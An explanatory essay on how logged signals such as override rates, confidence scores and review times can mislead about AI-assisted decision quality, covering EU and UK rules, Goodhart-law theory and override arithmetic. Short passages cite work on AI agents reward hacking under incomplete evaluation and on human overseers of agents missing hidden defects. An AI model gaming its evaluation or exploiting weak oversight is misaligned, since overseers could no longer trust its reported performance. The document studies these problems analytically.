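# Goodhart's law in AI governance metrics: why logged signals can mislead about decision quality

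## What AI systems log about their decisions, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people attach rewards or penalties to it. It began in monetary economics, and writers have since applied it to school tests, hospital statistics and academic citations. It also matters for AI governance, the rules and checks that organisations and regulators use to control AI systems. Organisations that use AI to make or support decisions often judge those decisions by what the software records, such as the model's confidence score, how often staff overruled it and how long they took. These records are a good account of what happened on the screen but a much weaker guide to whether the decision was right, and they may become weaker still when somebody's pay or permission to operate depends on them.

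Take a benefits office in which an AI model reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it, and a caseworker then confirms the recommendation or replaces it. For each claim the software writes an entry in a log, which might hold:

- the case number, the date and the time
- the version of the model and the data it read
- the recommendation (refuse) and the model's confidence score (0.91)
- the caseworker's user name
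- the times at which the caseworker opened and closed the case, 48 seconds apart
- the caseworker's action (confirmed), with a typed reason if the office asks for one

A bank that uses a model to recommend loans would have a similar log. Neither log records whether the decision was right, which is what matters most to the person affected. Nobody in the office knows that when the software writes the entry.

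Most of these fields appear in AESIA's *12 records guide*, a non-binding guide from the Spanish agency that supervises AI. Its list of common log contents also includes "metrics for the quality of the results (e.g. accuracy)". But calculating accuracy requires comparing outputs with correct answers, which somebody has to obtain from outside the log. A companion guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), gives the invented example of a system that grants aid to families. The officials in the example should see how accurately the system predicts the cases of social exclusion "that finally occur", which can be measured only after the events.

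The entry also records little about what the caseworker did. *Confirmed after 48 seconds* could describe someone who knew the file well or someone who clicked through it while on the phone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the same criticism of current practice in general, arguing that logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what and from how people exercised oversight.

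### Signals, metrics, proxies and targets

Decision quality means how often final decisions are right, and how serious the errors are, judged by a standard independent of the log. In the benefits office, that standard would be the entitlement rules applied to the claimant's true circumstances. The seriousness of errors matters because refusing a disabled claimant a year's income is a worse mistake than overpaying someone by a few pounds.

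A logged signal is anything a system records automatically about a decision, such as the review time, a confidence score, or an override. A confidence score is the probability that the model is right, either reported by the model or computed by engineers from its outputs. In an override, a human replaces the AI's output with a different decision.

A governance metric is a number computed from logged signals and used to judge, permit or manage an AI system. For example, the override rate is the share of human-reviewed outputs that the reviewer overrode, and the approval rate is the share that the reviewer accepted unchanged. If caseworkers review 1,000 recommendations, replace 30 and accept the other 970 unchanged, the override rate is 3% and the approval rate is 97%.

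A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. The override rate becomes a proxy for decision quality when a director reads that 3% as a sign that the model is good. Another director might read the same 3% as a sign of rubber-stamping (approving outputs without examining them). A target is a metric to which someone attaches a reward, a penalty or a permission. The override rate on a dashboard becomes a target when team leaders' appraisals depend on it.

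### Why organisations rely on the log

Offices still have good reasons to rely on logs. Log entries take almost no work to produce, appear within seconds, and cover every case. Establishing decision quality takes much more work. To check a single refusal properly, a second officer has to gather the evidence again, and few offices could do that for every claim.

Outcomes are slow to show whether a decision was right, and often they never do. A bank learns over months or years whether a borrower repaid. It may never learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, unless another lender made the loan. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may expose the error by appealing, but if the claimant gives up, no record shows the error.

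Checking a sample of past decisions is the usual compromise. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, discusses the limits of this approach in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. Reviewers look at sampled decisions after they have taken effect, so any error they find may already have caused harm. Reviewers can also miss errors in the sample, and errors outside it can escape notice altogether. A large part of the log's appeal is that it covers every case, but it records activity rather than decision quality.

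### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets extensive requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating eligibility for public benefits (point 5(a)) and evaluating creditworthiness (point 5(b)), which the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover in separate chapters. For these systems, three articles govern logs and the people who review outputs.

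*Article 12* in the European Commission's online edition requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records should help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For those systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. It does not have to show whether the match was correct. Because the article lists no fields for benefits or credit models, it does not expressly require them to record overrides.

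The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. The article doesn't specify how often they should do any of this.

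The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Outcomes can take longer than that to appear. A lender that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the entries for most bad loans before the borrowers stopped paying. Banks instead keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

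These duties do not bind anyone yet. Legislators postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. A system already in use when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The benefits office therefore has a final deadline, but a bank may never have to comply if it keeps its old credit model without significant design changes.

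The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in its *Human review* guidance to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. It also wants reviewers to have manageable caseloads and enough independence to influence senior decisions, and it suggests mystery shopping as an option for testing whether their input is meaningful.

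British law gives organisations another reason to watch that log. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 5 February 2026 new provisions replaced a general ban on fully automated significant decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system of safeguards. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the provisions cover decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. An organisation that wants to stay outside them must be able to show that its reviewers influence its decisions, and it may be tempted to offer a respectable override rate as proof.

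Articles 12, 14 and 26 and the ICO's guidance on human review set no numerical threshold for overrides, so an office that holds its caseworkers to a fixed override rate cannot cite them as the source of the number. The articles contain no rate below which oversight counts as a sham or above which a model counts as unfit. The ICO does ask organisations to document target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances when they test a system, but organisations choose those figures themselves, and the figures concern accuracy, which nobody can compute without right answers. A limit could still exist elsewhere. Article 26 allows banks to meet their monitoring duty by following financial services law, which has its own rules, and AESIA noted that a European standard on logging and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025.

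The EDPS calls human oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Its paper offers no legal interpretation, so this test is not binding. The test is close to the definition of decision quality above, and for the same reason nobody can apply it from the log alone.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers lean on it "for control purposes." A regularity here is a pattern in past data. For example, a central bank might notice that spending has long moved in step with the quantity of money, and try to steer spending by controlling that quantity. But the pattern arose when nobody was using it to control spending. Once the central bank does, banks and borrowers can change their behaviour, and the pattern may not hold.

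The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics, in versions that go back to 1969. According to Campbell's law, the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more reason people have to falsify it, and the more likely it is to damage "the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about damage goes beyond Goodhart's sentence. A caseworker under pressure to reach a certain override rate may leave a misleading log and may also make worse decisions about claimants.

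The wording people usually quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar formulation the year before. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also stronger. Goodhart described a tendency, whereas Strathern's sentence, read literally, applies to every targeted measure. That seems too strong to us, because a measure under pressure can keep some of its value, and how much it keeps has to be determined case by case. All three statements are adages, and none specifies how large the effect is.

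### Poor proxies, decaying proxies and surrogation

People invoke Goodhart's law for almost any bad metric, and this runs together problems that call for different repairs.

Some proxies are poor measures even before anyone sets a target for them. Review time is plausibly one, since a long review can mean careful reading or a slow computer. Another is the number of debt notices issued under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued notices where the two disagreed. According to the EDPS, performance targets favoured the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. The target did damage, but the number of notices had never shown whether the debts were real, so removing the target would have eased the pressure on staff without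 making the count a measure of accuracy.

Other proxies are informative until someone makes them targets. Suppose caseworkers override a model's recommendations when they see a mistake, so the office can detect a faulty model update from a jump in the override rate. The director, worried about rubber-stamping, then requires every caseworker to override at least 3% of recommendations. Caseworkers below 3% near the end of the month can override a few borderline recommendations to reach it, and the rate then mostly reflects the requirement instead of the model's mistakes. Theorists distinguish four mechanisms by which a useful signal can fail in this way.

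Pressure can also lower the override rate. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers were allowed to override it. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In such an office, a low override rate is evidence about the managers and provides very little information about how well the algorithm sorted job seekers. The EDPS also mentions heavy workloads, insufficient training and a lack of clear guidelines, so the managers' fear was only one of several reasons advisers made fewer overrides.

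Surrogation, by contrast, is a mistake in people's beliefs. The management accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler coined the term in 2012 for managers' tendency to lose sight of the goal behind a measure and act as though the measure were the goal. A director who sees overrides fall from 4% to 1% and sincerely reports that decisions have improved as a result has surrogated. This differs from gaming, where a caseworker who pads the override count knows it is false and might admit that to an auditor in private.

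Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that surrogation was worse when managers' pay depended on the measure. But it persisted without that incentive, and even when maximising the measure cost participants money, which suggests that greed doesn't fully explain it. Paying managers on several measures of a strategy instead of one reduced the effect. In a later study, Tayler and other colleagues found that managers can surrogate on a measure simply because it is reported to them, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. If this carries over to AI governance, an override rate could start misleading readers as soon as it appears on a dashboard, before anyone has made it a target.

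These experiments concerned business strategy, not the review of AI outputs, so their findings may not carry over. The same caution applies to a more hopeful result from Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher. Bentley found that people who could explain their decisions in a written narrative distorted those decisions less to suit the measure and also surrogated less. This modestly supports the ICO's advice that organisations should record the reasons for an override along with the override itself.

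## Theory: how a useful signal fails under pressure

A metric can mislead even a director who keeps its goal in mind. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, expanding a list Garrabrant published the year before. In the paper's basic model, a regulator wants a high value of some goal but can see only a metric, so the regulator accepts whatever scores above a threshold on that metric. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection pressure breaks the statistical relationship between metric and goal. In the benefits office, the director is the regulator and the goal is decision quality.

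### Four ways for a signal to fail

Suppose the director chooses the model with the highest average confidence score out of ten. Higher confidence may well go with higher accuracy across the ten models. But a score can be high because the model is accurate or because the score overstates its accuracy, and the top score is probably high for both reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for a large error in the score. This happens even if nobody is dishonest or changes their behaviour, and they regard it as unavoidable whenever a metric is inexact. The problem is fairly mild, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes it as the easiest form to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to mark down a high score.

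*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes the metric outside the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal. Imagine that the office's override rate has always been between 3% and 8%, and that it was lower in months when the model made fewer mistakes. The director concludes that fewer overrides are better and tests screen layouts, keeping whichever produces the fewest, until the rate is close to zero. The rate mostly followed the model's mistakes when it was between 3% and 8%, but near zero it may be low because the chosen layout hides the evidence caseworkers need to spot a mistake.

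Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings become a poor guide to wind damage. They also describe a milder version, in which the true relationship is the same everywhere but people have fitted too simple a curve to a narrow range of data. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply. The director's records from the 3% to 8% range would contain no warning of such a change.

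Review time can fail through *causal* Goodhart. In the log, longer reviews may go with more caught mistakes, because careful reading both takes time and turns up mistakes. The director has engineers disable the approve button for the first 60 seconds. Average review time rises at once, but caseworkers spend the extra seconds on email instead of reading more carefully. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, because the director raised the metric directly without changing how carefully caseworkers read.

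The director could also intervene at an intermediate step. If reviews take longer when caseworkers find a problem because they have to write a note about it, requiring a note on every case will lengthen reviews without uncovering more problems. Or the director could act on the shared cause, for example by cutting caseloads so that everyone reads carefully. That improves decisions, but once everyone reads carefully, the remaining differences in review time may come mostly from long files and slow computers, making the metric less informative.

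Something similar can happen with language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical case in which longer answers are better because they are more informative. A model trained to score answers may then reward length, and choosing answers with high scores produces longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. Suppose a bank sends every AI-approved loan above £50,000 to a senior reviewer and uses the share of loans that need senior review as a measure of risk. A loan officer who wants to avoid the delay can enter a £90,000 loan as two loans of £45,000. The log then shows no senior review, although the bank has lent the same money to the same person. When the bank wrote the rule, each borrower had one loan on file, so nobody considered that the number of loans per borrower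 could change. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent finds a neglected factor of this kind and changes it to improve the metric.

If the bank pays a bonus for fast approvals and the officer splits loans to earn it, Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A fraudster who splits applications to escape scrutiny does not need an incentive from the bank.

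These categories are disputed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's original list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, since Goodhart wrote about control and not about picking a winner from a list. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives a formula for how reports shift once the people making them know how they are scored, and classes the shift as causal, though someone who shades a report to win approval could as easily count as an adversary. The categories are still useful to an office because they need different fixes. Marking down a model's confidence score corrects for the winner's likely error, but no such correction would detect the split loans.

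### How much of an apparent gain is real

The regressional case has a simple formula. Write

M = G + error

where G is a model's true accuracy and M is its average confidence score, each measured as a difference from the average of all the candidate models. Assume that G and the error are independent, that both have a mean of zero, and that both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). How much better than average should the director expect a model with score m to be?

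The derivation uses variance, which measures how widely a quantity varies, and covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Because the error is independent of G, the covariance of G and M is just var(G), and the variance of M is var(G) + var(error). Now take the quantity G − kM and choose the number k so that this quantity has zero covariance with M. That requires

var(G) − k × (var(G) + var(error)) = 0

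so k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)). For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence. Learning that M = m therefore leaves the expected value of G − kM at zero, and it follows that

expected G, given M = m, is m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. A model whose confidence score is 8 points above the average is, on average, 4 points more accurate, and the other 4 points are error. The real share of the gain rises to 80% if the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, and falls to 25% if it has three times the goal's variance. The fraction equals the square of the correlation between M and G, so even a correlation of 0.7, which many people would consider strong, means that only about half of the apparent gain is real.

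Searching through more candidates does not change this fraction, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes for picking the best of N options by a noisy score. Suppose accuracy and error each have a standard deviation of 3 points. The top-scoring of 10 models would then score about 6.5 points above average and be about 3.3 points more accurate than average, while the top-scoring of 100 would score 10.6 points above average and be 5.3 points more accurate. The paper concludes that stronger optimisation "does not help". That is true of the fraction, but the winner's accuracy still rises with more candidates. The director who searched through 100 models overestimated the winner's accuracy by more, but also ended up with a better model.

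The formula requires M and G to be on the same scale. Confidence and accuracy are both percentages, but the office would have to convert review time into an estimate of accuracy before using the formula, and the conversion would add its own errors.

### Why some targets keep working

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to the goal as the threshold on the metric rises towards its upper limit. They define four outcomes:

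| Outcome | Correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers | Expected goal among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The outcome is the benign one when the goal and the error are independent and both normally distributed. The correlation fades because the top scorers all have nearly the same score, so the score is of little use for ranking them. But a model still needs real quality, on average, to score that high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation fades extremely slowly in this case.

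The benign case is a problem for the claim that every target fails. Strathern's sentence is true of this case in a way, because under enough pressure the measure stops being a good measure of the differences among the top candidates. Yet an office that used it as a target would have better models than one that chose at random. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI might cause a catastrophe, accepts the general point that the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful.

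Majka and El-Mhamdi did not model anyone who games the metric, so their result applies better to choosing among ready-made models than to managing caseworkers, who can react to the metric. The result also depends on what the errors are like.

### Heavy tails and errors that depend on the goal

In a normal distribution, the probability of an error falls very quickly as its size grows. An error more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 4,700 times rarer than one more than three above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of large errors falls much more slowly. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by roughly the same number however large the error already is.

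Suppose a ministry ranks 1,000 benefits offices by cases closed per hour, as a proxy for correct decisions per hour. Most of the counts are off by a few cases, but one office's software wrongly logs every page refresh as a closed case, which adds hundreds. That office will top the ranking, though its real performance will probably be ordinary.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a score is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal value among the very highest scorers falls back to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value rises without limit as the score increases.

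El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the goal changes as selection on a metric becomes stricter, using a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with a power-law tail. The goal at first improved, then fell sharply back towards the average. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that, with a correlation of ρ between metric and goal, selecting a smaller fraction than the square root of (1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which few governance metrics are likely to come near. But the rule is for heavy-tailed errors, and an office whose errors are close to normal can be much more selective.

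If the error is independent of the goal, selection cannot do worse on average than picking at random, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold. The office can do worse than random on average only if the error depends on the goal.

Such errors are easy to imagine. A model might overstate its accuracy most on the kinds of claim it handles worst. For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi generalise the fraction derived above to

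(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(error) + 2c)

where c is the covariance between goal and error. Take a goal with a variance of 1, an error with a variance of 4, and a covariance of −1.5, so that the error tends to be highest where the goal is lowest. The fraction is then −0.25, and every extra point on the metric goes with a loss of a quarter of a point on the goal. This happens without any heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by requiring the goal to vary more than the error, and under that condition the outcome remains benign whatever the covariance.

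In their example of the strong outcome, the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, so that large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. Once the threshold is high enough, doubling it divides the expected goal by about four when the tail's shape parameter is 3, and by about eight when the parameter is 4, which gives a thinner tail. So heavier tails are not always worse once the error depends on the goal. The example is constructed, however, and does not show that any real metric behaves this way. Papers also differ in what they mean by "strong". El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for a negative correlation among the top scorers, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) follows them.

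Ordinary checks of a measure may not reveal that it will fail under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet strict enough selection makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. This happens because the most extreme errors are most likely for the worst options. They also simulated a simple recommender system with 100,000 different settings, across which the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the settings was 56,539. The measure was based on an underestimate of how far users' tastes would drift towards whatever the system showed them.

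Override rates, approval rates and confidence scores cannot exceed 100%, so their errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. For these signals, the greater worry is probably that the error depends on the goal. Review times and case counts have no such ceiling, so their errors could be heavy-tailed. There is little direct evidence about which problem is likely for logged signals. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found the scores consistent with light tails. Both models were fairly small and are now old, and the team cautioned that independence between error and quality "seems to be violated in practice".

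### Rewarding one task out of several

A caseworker does several tasks, and the log records only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who can pay only for measured results and a worker who divides effort among tasks. A higher reward for the measured task makes the worker put more effort into it and, if the tasks compete for the same time and attention, less into the unmeasured ones.

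One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills in the tests. A caseworker who gets a bonus for closing cases has a similar reason to spend less time on the evidence, and the log would show only an improvement.

How large the bonus should be depends on how strongly the tasks compete. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus is

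B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

scaled down to allow for noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. B₁ is the value to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ comes from the worker's costs of effort. It is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces.

Suppose a unit of effort on speed is worth 1 to the office, a unit of careful reading is worth 2, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of careful reading. The net value of a unit of speed is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the office should pay no bonus for speed even if its log measures speed perfectly. If speed displaced more reading than that, the best bonus would be negative.

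Tasks do not always compete, though. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as complements when effort on one makes extra effort on the other easier. If handling many claims helps caseworkers recognise a wrong one, a bonus for volume might also improve their reading, and the formula gives a larger bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best when the work is worthless without the unmeasured task and both tasks draw on a single pool of attention. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for many caseworkers, but a fixed wage would do little for an office whose staff no longer read the files. In the model, the employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a reward for measured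 results does not compete with unmeasured work.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that an agent's output has more dimensions of quality than its evaluation covers, and that the agent has limited computation to divide among those dimensions. They prove that the agent will put too little computation into the uncovered dimensions, whichever training method its developers use. They also prove that the evaluated share of quality shrinks towards zero as agents gain tools, if each pair of tools can interact in new ways and evaluation resources grow more slowly than the number of pairs. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

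The proof does not establish how large the problem is. The size depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's true aims, drives the agent's behaviour. A dimension the evaluation doesn't cover receives a fraction 1 − λ of the weight the designer would give it, which is 95% if λ is 0.05 and 10% if λ is 0.9. The proof requires only that λ be above zero, so it covers trivial distortions as well as disastrous ones. The model also assumes that every dimension competes for one fixed budget, which excludes complementary tasks.

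### What the models leave unknown

None of these models can give the size of the effect in a particular office or AI model. To calculate how much of a gain is real, the director needs the variance of the error, and estimating that requires comparing the metric with correct answers for a sample of cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in real settings people have access to neither the goal nor the error. Wang and Huang's λ has to come from comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. To use Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the office would need to know how much careful reading a bonus displaces, which its log does not record.

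A sample of past cases would help, but it shows only how well the metric tracked the goal before the metric became a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends validating a proxy under the pressure it will face. Samples are also bad at revealing heavy tails. An auditor who checked 200 of the ministry's 1,000 offices at random would have an 80% chance of missing the one with the logging fault, even though the ranking would put that office first.

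## What an override count can and cannot tell you

An override can correct an error or introduce one. If the AI wrongly recommends refusing a claim and the caseworker grants it, the override saves the claimant from an error. If the AI was right to recommend refusal, granting the claim creates an error that the AI alone would not have made. The override rate counts both cases, so it measures how often reviewers disagree with the AI, not how often they are right to disagree.

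### The arithmetic of overrides

Three numbers describe how a team reviews yes/no recommendations:

- e, the AI's error rate
- h, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers override
- f, the false override rate, which is the share of right AI outputs that reviewers override

Out of all outputs, a share e is wrong, and reviewers override a fraction h of those. The other 1 − e are right, and reviewers override a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives

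override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

A final decision is wrong if the reviewer accepted a wrong output or overrode a right one. Since a yes/no decision has only one alternative, overriding a wrong output always corrects it. So

remaining error = e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f

Every override raises the override rate, but correct overrides lower the remaining error while false ones raise it. A higher override rate can therefore go with better or worse decisions.

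Many decisions, such as how much benefit to pay, have more than two possible answers. A caseworker can replace one wrong amount with another. If this happens in a share w of the catches, the remaining error grows by e × h × w, but the override rate stays the same.

### Three teams with 50 overrides each

Three teams that each review 1,000 recommendations and override 50 all have an override rate of 5% and an approval rate of 95%.

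| Team | Wrong AI outputs | Wrong outputs caught | False overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Team A catches half of the AI's mistakes and never overrides a right answer (e = 10%, h = 50%, f = 0), so its review halves the number of errors. Team B has the same AI but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones and overrides 5% of each, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 140. Team C has a much better AI, with an error rate of 1%, and catches half of its mistakes, but also makes 45 false overrides. It ends up with 50 errors, compared with 10 for the AI alone. Teams A and C make equally accurate decisions after review, although review reduced Team A's errors and greatly increased Team C's.

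Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived the full range of results that a given override rate allows. If an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 50 overrides can leave anything from 50 errors, if every override is correct, to 150, if every one is false. Team A is at the best end of this range and team B is near the worst. Team C could only have ended with between 40 and 60 errors, so it would have done worse than the AI alone even if it had chosen its 50 overrides perfectly. This happens whenever the override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate, because most of the overrides must then be false.

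### What happens when the count becomes a target

Now suppose the director decides that 50 overrides is too few and tells team B to reach 100. The team still can't recognise the AI's mistakes, so it overrides another 50 cases at random from the 950 it had accepted, 95 of which are wrong. On average, the new overrides will fix 5 errors and create 45, bringing the expected total to 180 errors.

If e is the AI's error rate, each random override adds 1 − 2e errors on average, or 0.8 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when an AI is right more than half the time, reviewers who cannot tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones can at best expect to match its accuracy, which they do by never overriding it. Random overrides can hurt a good team too. If team A has already found every mistake it can and fills the rest of a quota of 100 overrides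 at random, its expected errors rise from 50 to about 95.

The target could also work as the director hopes. If it made team B read the files properly and find 50 more real mistakes, errors would fall from 140 to 90. The log would show 100 overrides in either case.

Comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate would not reveal the problem. After the target, team B overrides 10% of outputs from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. A perfect reviewer would also override 10%, but would make no errors, while team B makes 180.

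### Why the log cannot supply the missing numbers

The log gives the director one equation with three unknowns, e, h and f. It records the AI's recommendation and the caseworker's final decision, but the unknowns depend on which of the two was right when they differed and whether both were wrong when they agreed.

Treating the caseworker's decision as the right answer can misstate the AI's error rate. Every override then counts as an AI mistake, so the AI appears to have an error rate of 5% in all three teams, when the true rates are 10%, 10% and 1%. This method also can't be used to check the reviewers, because it assumes they are always right.

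The developer's test results might supply an estimate of e if the test cases resembled the claims the office receives, but h and f would still be unknown. Knowing e and the override rate narrows the possible results to Schoeffer and colleagues' range, which for teams A and B is 100 errors wide.

Recording more of what reviewers do would help less than one might expect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 people oversaw AI agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, which would have looked like diligent review in a log, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. The paper concludes that neither activity, nor confidence, nor a correct final result is enough by itself to show that someone is really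 overseeing an agent.

### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

Waiting for the outcome does not always solve the problem, because the decision can determine which outcomes anyone sees, as with a bank's rejected applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) names this difficulty and illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

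D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from consulting for a small-loans company. Repayment data could show whether the model was right to refuse loans human officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve loans they had refused.

An officer who grants a loan against the model's advice may later learn that it was a mistake, but one who refuses a loan against its advice will probably never find out. An override target would therefore give officers a reason to prefer overrides that refuse loans, because nobody can check them. This would mainly harm applicants. As D'Amour points out, the visible errors in lending mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones mostly hurt the people it turns away.

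A randomised trial can recover part of the missing information. Suppose a bank assigns 2,000 applications at random, so that officers decide 1,000 of them with the AI's advice and 1,000 without it:

- With advice, officers approve 700 loans, of which 650 are repaid and 50 default.
- Without advice, they approve 720, of which 640 are repaid and 80 default.

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But because the bank assigned applications at random, each group should contain about the same number, R, of people who would repay a loan. With advice, the officers made 50 errors by lending to people who defaulted and R − 650 by refusing people who would have repaid. Without advice, the figures were 80 and R − 640. When the bank subtracts one total from the other, R cancels out, showing that the advice prevented 40 errors.

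Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues proved in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that this kind of comparison works without knowing either group's error rate. It requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the officer's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, officers told borrowers their scores and this changed how the borrowers behaved.

A study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk-assessment tool that recommended either cash bail or release without payment. Judges saw the recommendation in a random subset of hearings. They went against it in 24.5% of the 948 hearings where they saw it, and their decisions differed from it in 30.1% of the 943 where they did not. Showing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, but it did not significantly change how often judges were wrong, so the greater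 agreement was not a sign of better decisions.

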